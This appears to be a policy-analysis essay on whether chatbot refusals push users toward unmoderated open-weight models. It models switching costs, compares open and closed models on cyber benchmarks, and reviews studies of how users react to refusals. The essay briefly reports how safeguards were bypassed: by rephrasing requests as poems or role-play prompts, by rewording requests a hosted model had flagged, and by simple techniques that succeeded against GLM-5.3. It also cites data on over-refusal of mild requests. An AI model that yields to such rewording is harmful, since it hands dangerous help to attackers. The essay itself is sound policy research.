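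Casual requests are also likely to do less harm than determined ones. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that misuse usually requires more than an AI model. A newly designed toxin, for instance, harms nobody until someone obtains the ingredients and makes it. A person who barely values the recipe is unlikely to do that. If a casual request does on average one-fiftieth of the harm of a determined one, the 90 extra severe acts would do less harm than two by determined users. They would still matter if the possible harm were very large.

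The example also assumes that severe answers take no extra effort to get after switching. But an unmoderated model may still refuse. Suppose getting past these refusals reduces a user's payoff by a further 10. The casual users gain only 8 from a severe answer, so they switch only for the mild answers. Severe acts under uniform refusal fall from 100 to 10, so a fairly small second barrier is enough to remove the whole effect.

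It is uncertain how much of a barrier today's open-weight models present. *Guardrails Under Test*, published in the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center (CTC Sentinel, 2026), reports a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism in which almost one-third of responses to requests for help with terrorism gave meaningful assistance. The test covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and gave each prompt only once. A user who tried again after a refusal would probably get further. The models as released therefore offer some resistance, but not consistently.

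People who leave because of refusals may never meet this second barrier. Someone who wants a chatbot that will write erotica has a good reason to download an uncensored version from the start, which may also answer severe requests. The barrier is more likely to stop people whose mild requests the ordinary version already answers.

The single number *q* combines two separate effects of quality. Users decide whether to switch based on how good they expect the answers to be, but the harm from a severe answer depends on whether it is correct. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing 599 participants' reactions to correct answers, invented ones and refusals. Participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the invented answers were less accurate than the correct ones. A poor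 model may therefore attract refused users but give little help to the dangerous ones. The refusals in this experiment cited a lack of knowledge or gave no reason, so people may react differently when a chatbot refuses on safety grounds.

### The harm of mild requests and the value of keeping users

The value of preventing 990 mild answers depends on how people would use them. If they are violent scenes for novelists, uniform refusal at a switching cost of 60 deprives 990 people of something worth 60 to each of them and protects nobody. If they are insults aimed at a classmate, preventing them is a benefit.

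Most categories of request contain both harmful and legitimate uses. Anderljung and Hazell propose weighing them with the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which multiplies two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The second is the share of misuse that the restriction prevents divided by the share of legitimate use that it prevents. If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it removes in benefit.

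Suppose a category contains 100 misuses that each do 3 units of harm and 900 legitimate uses that are each worth 1 unit. The ratio of total harm to total benefit is 300 to 900, or one-third. A filter that blocks 90% of the misuses and 30% of the legitimate uses has a ratio of blocking rates of 3. The product of the two ratios is 1, so the filter breaks even, preventing 270 units of harm while blocking 270 units of benefit.

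Displacement changes the second ratio. If four in ten of the blocked misusers get the same answer elsewhere but the legitimate users do without, the filter prevents only 162 units of harm, while legitimate users still lose 270 units of benefit. If both groups find other sources at the same rate, the product stays at 1. The formula covers only the category that the provider is restricting, so a provider worried about severe requests that displaced users make later would have to count those separately.

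The case for keeping users on a hosted model also assumes that the provider's oversight is useful. Anderljung and Hazell argue that a provider can keep records of what its model produced and for whom, which could help the police stop an attack or trace the people behind it. The provider can also look for patterns across a user's requests, since someone who repeatedly asks for text suited to fraud is more suspicious than someone who asks once. They add that such monitoring often works best when users do not know the details, just as speed cameras work better when drivers do not know where they are.

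In the example with a switching cost of 40, answering mild requests keeps 990 users where the provider can see them, including all 90 casual ones. If one of them tries a severe request, the provider can refuse it and keep a record. Under uniform refusal, that person would already have left. The determined users leave either way, but they may make a severe request on the hosted model first if it meets their mild needs for long enough. Keeping users visible helps only if the provider acts on its records. Monitoring may also drive away people who care about privacy, like some members of r/LocalLLaMA.

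Gomes (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox* about limiting access to open-weight models. Gomes expects such limits to push people from partly auditable services to ones with hardly any oversight, unless they have an acceptable supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. Even with that alternative, people who specifically want to avoid oversight would leave, like the determined users in the example.

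As evidence, Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. This suggests that bans on useful tools are hard to enforce. It does not show that the bans increased total risk, and the tools' providers could often still monitor how employees used them, even if employers could not.

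### Users who give up, rephrase or look elsewhere

The example gives refused users only two choices, to switch or to go without, though real users have more. Criminologists have long argued about what offenders do when a crime is blocked. Barnes describes "hydraulic" theories, in which offenders feel almost compelled to offend and nearly always respond to a blocked opportunity by committing some other crime. On that view, preventing a crime in one place achieves little. Cornish and Clarke's *Understanding Crime Displacement* (1987) argues instead that offenders make choices, and that whether they turn to another crime depends on the opportunities, costs and benefits of the alternatives. The switching-cost calculation takes the same approach.

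Many refused users may give up. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated the effect of refusals using the fact that a chatbot sometimes refuses and sometimes answers near-identical prompts. In about half of the cases that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message in that conversation. The logs do not show whether these users dropped the idea or pursued it elsewhere.

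Uniform refusal does less damage when some refused users give up, but it still does some. Suppose that only 5% of the casual users and of those with purely mild needs ever consider switching, while all the determined users do. At a switching cost of 40, uniform refusal then leads to an average of 14.5 severe acts instead of 100, compared with 10 if the provider answers mild requests. Uniform refusal also prevents about 940 mild acts, so it now does less total harm unless a severe act is at least 209 times as harmful as a mild one. The ratio may well be lower for a phishing email and an insult, but it is surely higher for a usable weapon recipe and an erotic story.

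Other users try again on the same service. Kireyev used an AI model to classify 3,046 messages that people sent after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% used manipulation, threats or tricks such as asking the chatbot to play a character without rules. After an answered request, only 6.5% of messages used such tactics. Persistence sometimes works, and Michigan Public reports that people have obtained harmful answers by phrasing their requests as poems.

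Even a modest chance of getting an answer by rephrasing can keep a refused user from switching. Under uniform refusal with a switching cost of 40, casual users would gain only 16 by switching. If rephrasing takes little effort, a one-in-three chance of getting the mild answers is worth 20 to them, so they stay. Users with purely mild needs stay too, because they would gain only 8 by switching. Determined users would gain 88, so they still leave. Severe acts under uniform refusal fall back to 10, but the refusals also prevent fewer mild answers, since a third of the attempts succeed.

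A refused user has less reason to turn to an unmoderated model if a search engine can supply what they wanted. Someone refused an explanation of how a historical poison worked can probably find that explanation online in a minute. A search engine is much less useful to someone who wanted a story with their own characters, or edits to their own code. Uniform refusal is therefore most likely to push people towards unmoderated models when they want something made to order. Another company's chatbot may still give them what they want, unless every major provider refuses the same things.

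*Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) models social media platforms as competitors in a market for rules, where people whose speech one platform restricts can leave for another that allows it. Moderation can still make a platform larger, because other people join or stay once they see less of what they dislike. A chatbot provider gets little of this benefit. Its users do not see one another's conversations, so refusing one person's violent story does not improve the service for anyone else.

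### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

The switching-cost calculation assumes that unmoderated models already exist. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) considers the earlier decision of whether a developer should publish a model's weights, and asks who is delayed if the developer keeps them private.

Commey's model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or use a foreign model. Defenders, such as the volunteers and small organisations that maintain software, often lack these options. Opportunistic attackers misuse a model mainly when it is easy to get.

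If the developer withholds the model, adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random delay. Each group has a constant acquisition rate, λ, and waits 1/λ years on average. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey discounts later years at a rate ρ, so each group's discounted time with access is λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]. With ρ at 0.35, this is about 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Withholding the model gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

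Immediate release of a model benefits a group only while the group would otherwise lack a substitute. The expected gain at a given date is therefore the model's usefulness multiplied by the chance that the group would still lack a substitute. At the illustrative rates, about 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack one after a year, so if the model is equally useful to both, release adds more to the defenders' capability.

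This does not show that developers should publish. If the model were five times as useful for attack as for defence, release could help adversaries more than defenders even if adversaries found substitutes four times as fast. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get the capability, would gain nearly all of it from release. Publication is also irreversible. Commey finds that faster adversaries strengthen the case for release, and that release may become the better policy above some speed. But no such speed exists if opportunistic misuse or irreversible harm is serious enough.

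Delay is worth more if defenders use the time to prepare. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society can prepare for what bad actors will soon be able to do. Commey models a version in which selected defenders get the weights before the public. Early access gives them a real head start only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders deploy protections at a rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and making it longer hardly helps.

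The result most relevant to refusals concerns safeguards that users can remove. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries will strip them from any published model, so the safeguards can deter only opportunists, who will not bother to remove them. They also hinder defenders. Publishing with safeguards is therefore better than publishing without them when the misuse they deter outweighs the defensive work and other benefits they prevent, after allowing for any difference in irreversible harm.

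In Commey's illustrative figures, opportunistic misuse causes 0.62 units of harm a year, and safeguards deter 62% of it, preventing about 0.38 units. The safeguards also make defenders 13% less effective. If each unit of defensive capability prevents one unit of harm, this leads to about 0.20 units of additional harm a year, and other lost benefits amount to another 0.06. On these numbers, the safeguards are worthwhile even though anyone with enough skill can remove them.

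The same reasoning explains why a small second barrier made such a difference in the example with 1,000 users. It stopped the casual users, who accounted for all the extra severe acts, though not the determined ones. If developers keep training open-weight models to refuse severe requests, they may limit the damage from hosted models that refuse too much, as long as the people who leave do not go straight to uncensored versions.

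Commey's overall ranking of policies depends heavily on the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6%, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, keeping the model private in 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the input ranges, so these percentages are not probabilities, and nobody has measured the acquisition rates. The share for keeping the model private fell to 7.7% with narrower ranges and rose to 32.3% with wider ones.

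Commey models the release of weights and does not consider how a hosted model should respond to different requests. In one part of Commey's model, each group chooses how much effort to put into finding a substitute, and a group that values access more tries harder and finds one sooner. By the same logic, refusing someone's mild requests should lead that person to find a substitute sooner, because it makes the substitute more valuable to them. Commey does not draw this conclusion, but suggests extending the model so that effort responds to how strict the restriction is. A stricter policy could then lose some of its effect by encouraging people to find substitutes sooner.

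## Estimating how good and how costly the unmoderated alternative is

In the example with 1,000 users, the unmoderated model had a quality score of 0.8 for every kind of request. Real open-weight models are much better at some tasks than others, and this affects which users leave. Suppose the unmoderated model's answers are worth 0.95 times as much as the hosted model's for mild requests, such as fiction, but only 0.37 times as much for severe ones. Everything else stays the same, including the switching cost of 40.

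Under uniform refusal everyone still switches, because the unmoderated model's answers to mild requests alone are worth 57 (0.95 × 60). If the hosted model answers mild requests, nobody switches, because the unmoderated model's answers to severe requests are worth only 37 (0.37 × 100) even to a determined user. Uniform refusal now leads to 100 severe acts and answering mild requests leads to none, compared with 100 and 10 when quality was 0.8 for both kinds of request. Uniform refusal therefore adds the largest number of severe acts when the alternative handles mild requests well and severe ones poorly, although poor answers also do less harm. Once quality for severe requests rises above 0.4, the ten determined users switch under either policy.

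### The lag behind closed models

Evaluators usually express quality as a lag, which is how long ago the best closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) reached the same level. In mid-2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for computer attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

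The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI also did little to draw out the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

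Later releases have not clearly narrowed the gap in this field. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the model six to seven months behind closed models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. That index combines a different set of tests from AISI's, so the two figures do not show that the lag has grown.

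The lag is shorter for general ability. Epoch AI put it at four months on average in the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) extends the comparison to 3 December. The leading open-weight model on that date was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was two days old and 177 days behind. These figures also depend on the date of measurement, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights.

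The value of *q* depends on the task as well as on how far open models lag behind closed ones. A person who wants a limerick loses nothing by using a model that is six months old, so *q* is close to 1 however fast closed models improve. But a model that gets most of the way to a working attack may be useless to someone who needs one that works. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail by about 4.4 months, but that both kinds can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. The lag matters for tasks of eight to twelve hours, and few people who want a lewd story need help with tasks that long.

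### Quality for different kinds of task

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in several fields and reported the scores in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The table compares them with the best score among three closed models: Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
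| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 0.99 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 0.96 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 83.0 | 0.90 |
| CTF-Archive | Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 0.56 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 0.52 |
| ExploitBench | Building an attack from a known flaw | 21.4 | 57.2 | 0.37 |

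The ratios are only a rough guide to *q*, but they show that GLM-5.2 came close to the closed models at answering questions and fell well behind on long technical jobs, whether harmful or not. CAISI also switched off the closed models' external filters to measure the models' capabilities. A member of the public whose request those filters block would be comparing GLM-5.2 with no answer.

GLM-5.3 is considerably better at attacks. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives these scores from Z.ai's own documentation:

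| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym (two hours / six hours) | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 |

GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym than Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6), but it trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. Z.ai has an interest in reporting good scores, but its figure of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is close to the 21.4 that CAISI measured, which makes the figure for GLM-5.3 more believable. If that figure is right, an open model came close to Mythos Preview's score on this test less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

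Independent tests consistently show that GLM-5.3 is strong but weaker than the leading models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result for an open model.

An average score can hide a failure at the step that matters. In July 2026 the two government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But the test gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An attacker who needs full control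 would therefore have put *q* at about zero, not at the ratio of the two scores.

Kimi K3 did better on the simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that the remaining gap is less about computer security knowledge than about sustaining a long operation and recovering from setbacks. This would make open models more useful to a skilled attacker who can step in when the model gets stuck than to a beginner who cannot.

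Defensive work often needs less capability. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models declined to help. For log analysis, *q* may therefore be close to 1.

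Biology is much harder to judge. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks. Neither result shows how much the model would help someone make a weapon. Anyone designing a refusal policy should treat *q* for weapons work as unknown and try a wide range of values.

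For fiction, a provider could estimate *q* directly by collecting mild requests that its model refused, having both its own model and an open one answer them, and asking readers which answers they prefer without telling them which model wrote each. An even better measure would be how much time or money people would give up for the hosted model's version.

### Whether the open model answers, and how well it works when altered

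The quality of an alternative model matters only if it answers the request. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack without an openly malicious purpose. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's results for the earlier model are consistent with this finding. The second barrier, which removed the whole effect in the example with 1,000 users, seems to be low for computer attacks.

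Users who choose an uncensored version may lose some quality. An informal test compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, with a popular uncensored copy. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the score fell from 84.4% to 83.8%, which may be noise. The score fell more on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that have a popular but wrong answer, from 40.3% to 34.5% under one scoring method and from 58.3% to 51.4% under another. Earlier research on other models also found a larger loss on TruthfulQA.

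These losses would hardly matter to a novelist, but they could matter to someone following a dangerous procedure, because a model that repeats popular errors is a poor guide to a task where mistakes have serious consequences. Both tests use multiple-choice questions, however, so they provide little evidence about long technical work. A cautious estimate would reduce *q* by a few per cent for uncensored models, without assuming that they are too damaged to be dangerous.

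### What it costs to run an open-weight model

A user can run an open-weight model on a laptop, on rented hardware, or through a company that hosts it. Running costs recur with each request, so they reduce the value of each answer and do not count towards *F*.

The table gives rough numbers for each route, based on round, illustrative figures: $20 for an hour of the user's time, $2,000 for a suitable laptop and $3 an hour to rent a high-end graphics processor (GPU). The set-up times are also illustrative, at ten minutes for a host, two hours for a laptop and eight hours for rented hardware.

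| Route | Model | One-time cost | Running cost | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party host | The largest open models | About $3 of time | Under $1 per million tokens for GLM-5.2 in long automated runs | Opening an account |
| Laptop | About 27 billion parameters | $40 of time, or $2,040 with a new laptop | Electricity | Installing a program and choosing a model that fits |
| Rented hardware | A compressed GLM-5.3 | About $210 of time and rental | About $6 an hour | Managing a remote server |

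A laptop can hold only a fairly small model. A good one can fit a model with 27 billion parameters, which takes up 13.5 GB when compressed to half a byte per parameter, whereas Cornelißen gives 217 GB as the minimum for GLM-5.3. Small models may be enough for some harmful work. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of modest ability who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren thinks the same person could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine, but this is an expert's judgement that nobody in the case tested.

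The case also weakens the assumption that hosted models restrain such people. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker reworded those requests and carried on, so he had no reason to leave the hosted models.

Renting hardware gives access to much larger models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented machines with GPUs such as Nvidia's H200, which has 141 GB of memory. Two H200s could hold the smallest version of GLM-5.3 for about $6 an hour at the assumed price, or $4,320 if the user left them on for a 30-day month. Kimi K3 is far larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechInformed. At half a byte each, the parameters would fill almost ten H200s, and running the model would take more memory. A criminal group might go to this trouble, but few people would do so for an erotic story.

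Third-party hosting does the most to make switching easy, because the host has already done the difficult work of running the model. The Hugging Face page *GLM-5.3* links to a chat service where visitors can use the model in a browser. Hosting is a large business. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, usually a little less than a word) a day in August 2026. That was twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March.

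Hosted open models are cheap to use. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 (46 cents per million tokens) and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ordinary conversation may cost more per token, because automated runs repeatedly reread the same text and developers often charge less for reread text. Even so, generating as much text as a long novel would probably cost less than a dollar.

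However, some hosts apply their own rules. CAISI warns that GLM-5.2 may behave differently on hosted services than on the servers CAISI controlled, especially in tests of safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai built systems for GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Another company that hosts the same weights can add similar systems or leave them out.

A casual user who would gain $20 from switching would therefore open an account with a host but would not spend $40 worth of time running a model on a laptop. If most refused users are like this, uniform refusal mainly sends them to third-party hosts, and the damage depends on how those hosts treat severe requests. If a host has no rules, the low cost of switching to it also makes the original provider's policy less important. If switching costs $3, someone who values a severe answer at only $4, after allowing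 for its quality, would leave for that answer alone.

These averages hide large differences in skill. An experienced programmer can install a local model in a few minutes, while someone who has never used a command line may give up. A provider could measure this by asking ordinary users to set up each alternative, timing them and recording how many succeed. Skill also limits what people can do after installation. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-generated attacks researchers have seen are not very good, and that most attackers are not yet skilled enough to do what they aim to do.

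### What could make switching harder again

Chinese developers have begun to delay the release of weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security companies tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using their most capable models for attacks.

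Two weeks is short compared with a six-month lag. If defenders adopt protections at a rate of 0.5 a year, as in Commey's example of a head start, only about 2% would finish in two weeks. Partners can fix individual flaws faster than that, so the delay may still be useful. But it raises the switching cost only while it lasts, and one company's decision does not bind the others.

Restrictions on chips could slow the development of new open models, but the evidence for a large effect is weak. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the lag that AISI measures on cyber tasks has still shortened since 2025, though it might have shortened further without the restrictions. The restrictions also cannot affect weights that people have already downloaded, or models from American companies. By Raschka's measure, the best open model on 3 December would have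 been 177 days behind instead of 93 if Chinese developers had stopped publishing weights before Kimi K3.1 Pro and users had turned to Amazon's Ergo.

Some developers of open models may also depend on closed ones. An American official has accused Moonshot of distillation, training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder suggests that the weak results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on computer attacks fit this accusation. A model trained this way would learn little about subjects on which the original refuses to help. If the accusation is right, closed providers could slow some open models by detecting customers who collect answers in bulk. But a low score on attacks could have many other causes, and Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise finding flaws in controlled environments.

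Governments could restrict cloud computing by stopping Chinese developers from training models on rented chips abroad, which would have much the same effect as restricting exports. They could also require cloud companies to identify everyone who rents powerful hardware. Identity checks would discourage people who want to run a large model in private, but they would not affect people who run models on their own laptops. The checks would apply to users of third-party hosts only if governments extended the rule to those hosts.

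Developers can also influence hosts through licences. Kimi K3's licence requires larger hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed. Such an agreement could require monitoring for severe misuse, though a host that ignores the law would ignore the licence too. Outright bans on open weights look less likely in the United States for now, since Mozilla reports that Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

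Filtering training data is the most promising measure for the argument about refusals. Developers would remove dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it and nobody can recover it by removing refusals. In biology, researchers have had some success with small models, which did not regain the missing knowledge after moderate retraining. It is unclear whether filtering would work for the largest models, or when users supply the missing documents themselves.

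Filtering suits computer security less well because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge, and because Z.ai deliberately taught GLM-5.3 to find flaws. Where filtering works, it lowers *q* for severe requests but leaves it high for fiction, so determined users would have less reason to switch just to get answers to severe requests.

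## Measuring whether refused users leave

A refused user can open an account with a host of open-weight models in about ten minutes, but no published study appears to have counted how many do. Most of the evidence is indirect and covers how people rate refusals, how they divide work among several assistants, and which models they choose when switching is easy.

### How people vote on refusals

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, send a prompt to two models and judge which reply is better. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch sorted 3,500 replies by hand into ordinary answers, answers with a disclaimer, and refusals, and also distinguished ethical reasons from technical ones, such as having no access to live data. A language model trained on these labels then classified all the replies. It matched the hand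 labels on 88% of the replies set aside for testing.

Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, and most of the rest were split evenly between losses and ties. Technical refusals won 16% and ethical refusals only 8%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won 4%. After adjusting for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their replies, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. Since neither kind of refusal gives the user an answer, people seem to mind more when a model declines on ethical grounds than when it is unable to help.

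The penalty also varied with the request. Pasch ran the prompts that had drawn ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter, which left 70% of them unflagged. The unflagged prompts included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of the time and lost 55%, while refusals of flagged prompts won 11% and lost 43%. This fits the complaint that people most resent refusals of mild requests.

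However, these percentages do not account for whether the other model also refused. Two models are more likely to both refuse a prompt when it asks for something illegal, and a user who sees two refusals will probably call it a tie. Refusals of prompts about illegal activity ended in ties 51% of the time, compared with 38% for unflagged prompts. Some of the apparent tolerance may therefore come from comparisons in which neither model answered. The results for sexual and violent prompts need particular caution because Pasch reports exactly the same rates for 42 sexual prompts as for 234 violent ones, which may be a copying error.

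### Simulating market shares from votes

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, use LMArena votes to estimate how different refusal policies would affect each language model's market share. They use a discrete choice model, a standard tool in economics for inferring what people value from the options they pick. It covers both people's preference for making risky prompts and their choice of the language model that gives the best response, allowing for the chance that it refuses.

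In the most common kind of discrete choice model, each option *j* has an average value *V<sub>j</sub>*, and individual tastes vary randomly around it. The probability that someone chooses *j* is exp(*V<sub>j</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*V*) over all the options. A researcher finds the values that best explain the observed choices, changes one input, such as a refusal rate, and recalculates the share of people choosing each option. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) fits a related model to LMArena data, letting tastes vary with the prompt, and finds that people differ mainly over style, such as tone, length and formatting. A vote therefore reflects more than whether a model answered.

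Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models give better responses and hold larger market shares than open-source models, but also refuse more often. These refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. In a simulation where every model follows the same moderation rules, the market may become more concentrated in favour of proprietary models.

An example with invented numbers shows how refusals can send risky prompts to a weaker model. Suppose an answer from a proprietary model is worth 1, an answer from an open model is worth 0, and a refusal from either is worth −2. Neither model refuses safe prompts, so the proprietary model gets 73% of them. If it refuses 60% of risky prompts, its average value for those prompts is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2), or −0.8. The open model refuses only 10% of them, so its average is −0.2 and it gets most of the risky prompts.

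| Refusal of risky prompts | Proprietary share of risky prompts | Proprietary share of all prompts | Risky prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary 60%, open 10% | 35% | 66% | 72% |
| Both 60% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Both 10% | 71% | 73% | 90% |

Common rules, strict or lax, increase the proprietary model's share because they remove the open model's only advantage. Someone worried about monopoly would prefer the first row, but in that row 65% of risky prompts go to the model that refuses least. Kireyev and Vitorino describe this as a trade-off between market concentration and safety.

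The strict common rule looks safest in the example, but it works only if open models follow it, and nobody can enforce it on weights that people have already downloaded. Under the lax rule, the proprietary provider can monitor more risky prompts, but more of them get an answer. To test a graded policy in the same way, a researcher would need to split risky prompts into mild and severe and let the proprietary model answer only the mild ones.

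Arena votes cannot show how many people would leave, because LMArena's users see both replies on one page, for free, and so have no switching cost. In the earlier model of a refused user, *F* is then zero, so anyone who values a refused answer at all gains by turning to a model that provides it. The simulated shares are therefore closer to what people would choose if every model were one click away than to what they would do if switching took two hours and a new laptop.

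LMArena also runs the open models itself, so a user who votes for one has not moved to an unmoderated model. Many visitors come to test models, and some of their risky prompts may be meant to find out what a model will refuse. These visitors may vote against a refusal even though they never wanted the answer.

### People who already use several assistants

Many people can easily switch to another hosted model. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants and weighted the results to match the population of users. Four in five had tried a second assistant. About 43% used different main assistants for different kinds of task. Claude, for example, was the main assistant for 7% of users but handled 33% of coding tasks.

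A refused user with a second account can paste the request there without leaving hosted models. Only 9.7% of people in the survey had used DeepSeek, the service most closely associated with open weights, in the past month, and 0.6% used it as their main assistant. All eight assistants in the survey were hosted services, so these figures do not cover people who run models on their own machines.

Zou asked which assistant people turn to when their usual one is unavailable. A future survey could ask which one they turned to the last time an assistant refused a request. People might not admit to severe requests, but they would probably discuss a refused request for a story or medical information.

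Researchers could also use Zou's survey method to compare the value of refused answers with the time and money needed to switch. Participants chose between imaginary subscriptions that varied in price and in how the provider handled conversations, so Zou could convert their preferences into dollars. They valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, and at $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. The subscriptions did not vary in how often the assistant refused. If they had, the experiment would have given a dollar value for mild answers.

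The result on human reviewers supports the earlier point that monitoring itself may drive some people away. People's stated values probably exaggerate this effect, though. More than 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

### Leaving a conversation and leaving a service

Logs of real conversations show what people did, rather than what they say they would do. In Kireyev's comparison of near-identical prompts, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 17.4 percentage points on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 13.4 points on the November 2023 version and 9.8 points on the January 2024 version.

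Simply comparing the later behavior of refused and unrefused users can greatly exaggerate how many leave because of refusals, since people who make risky requests tend to stop sooner even if they get an answer. With Koala-13b, an early open model, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Once Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked, the difference fell to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

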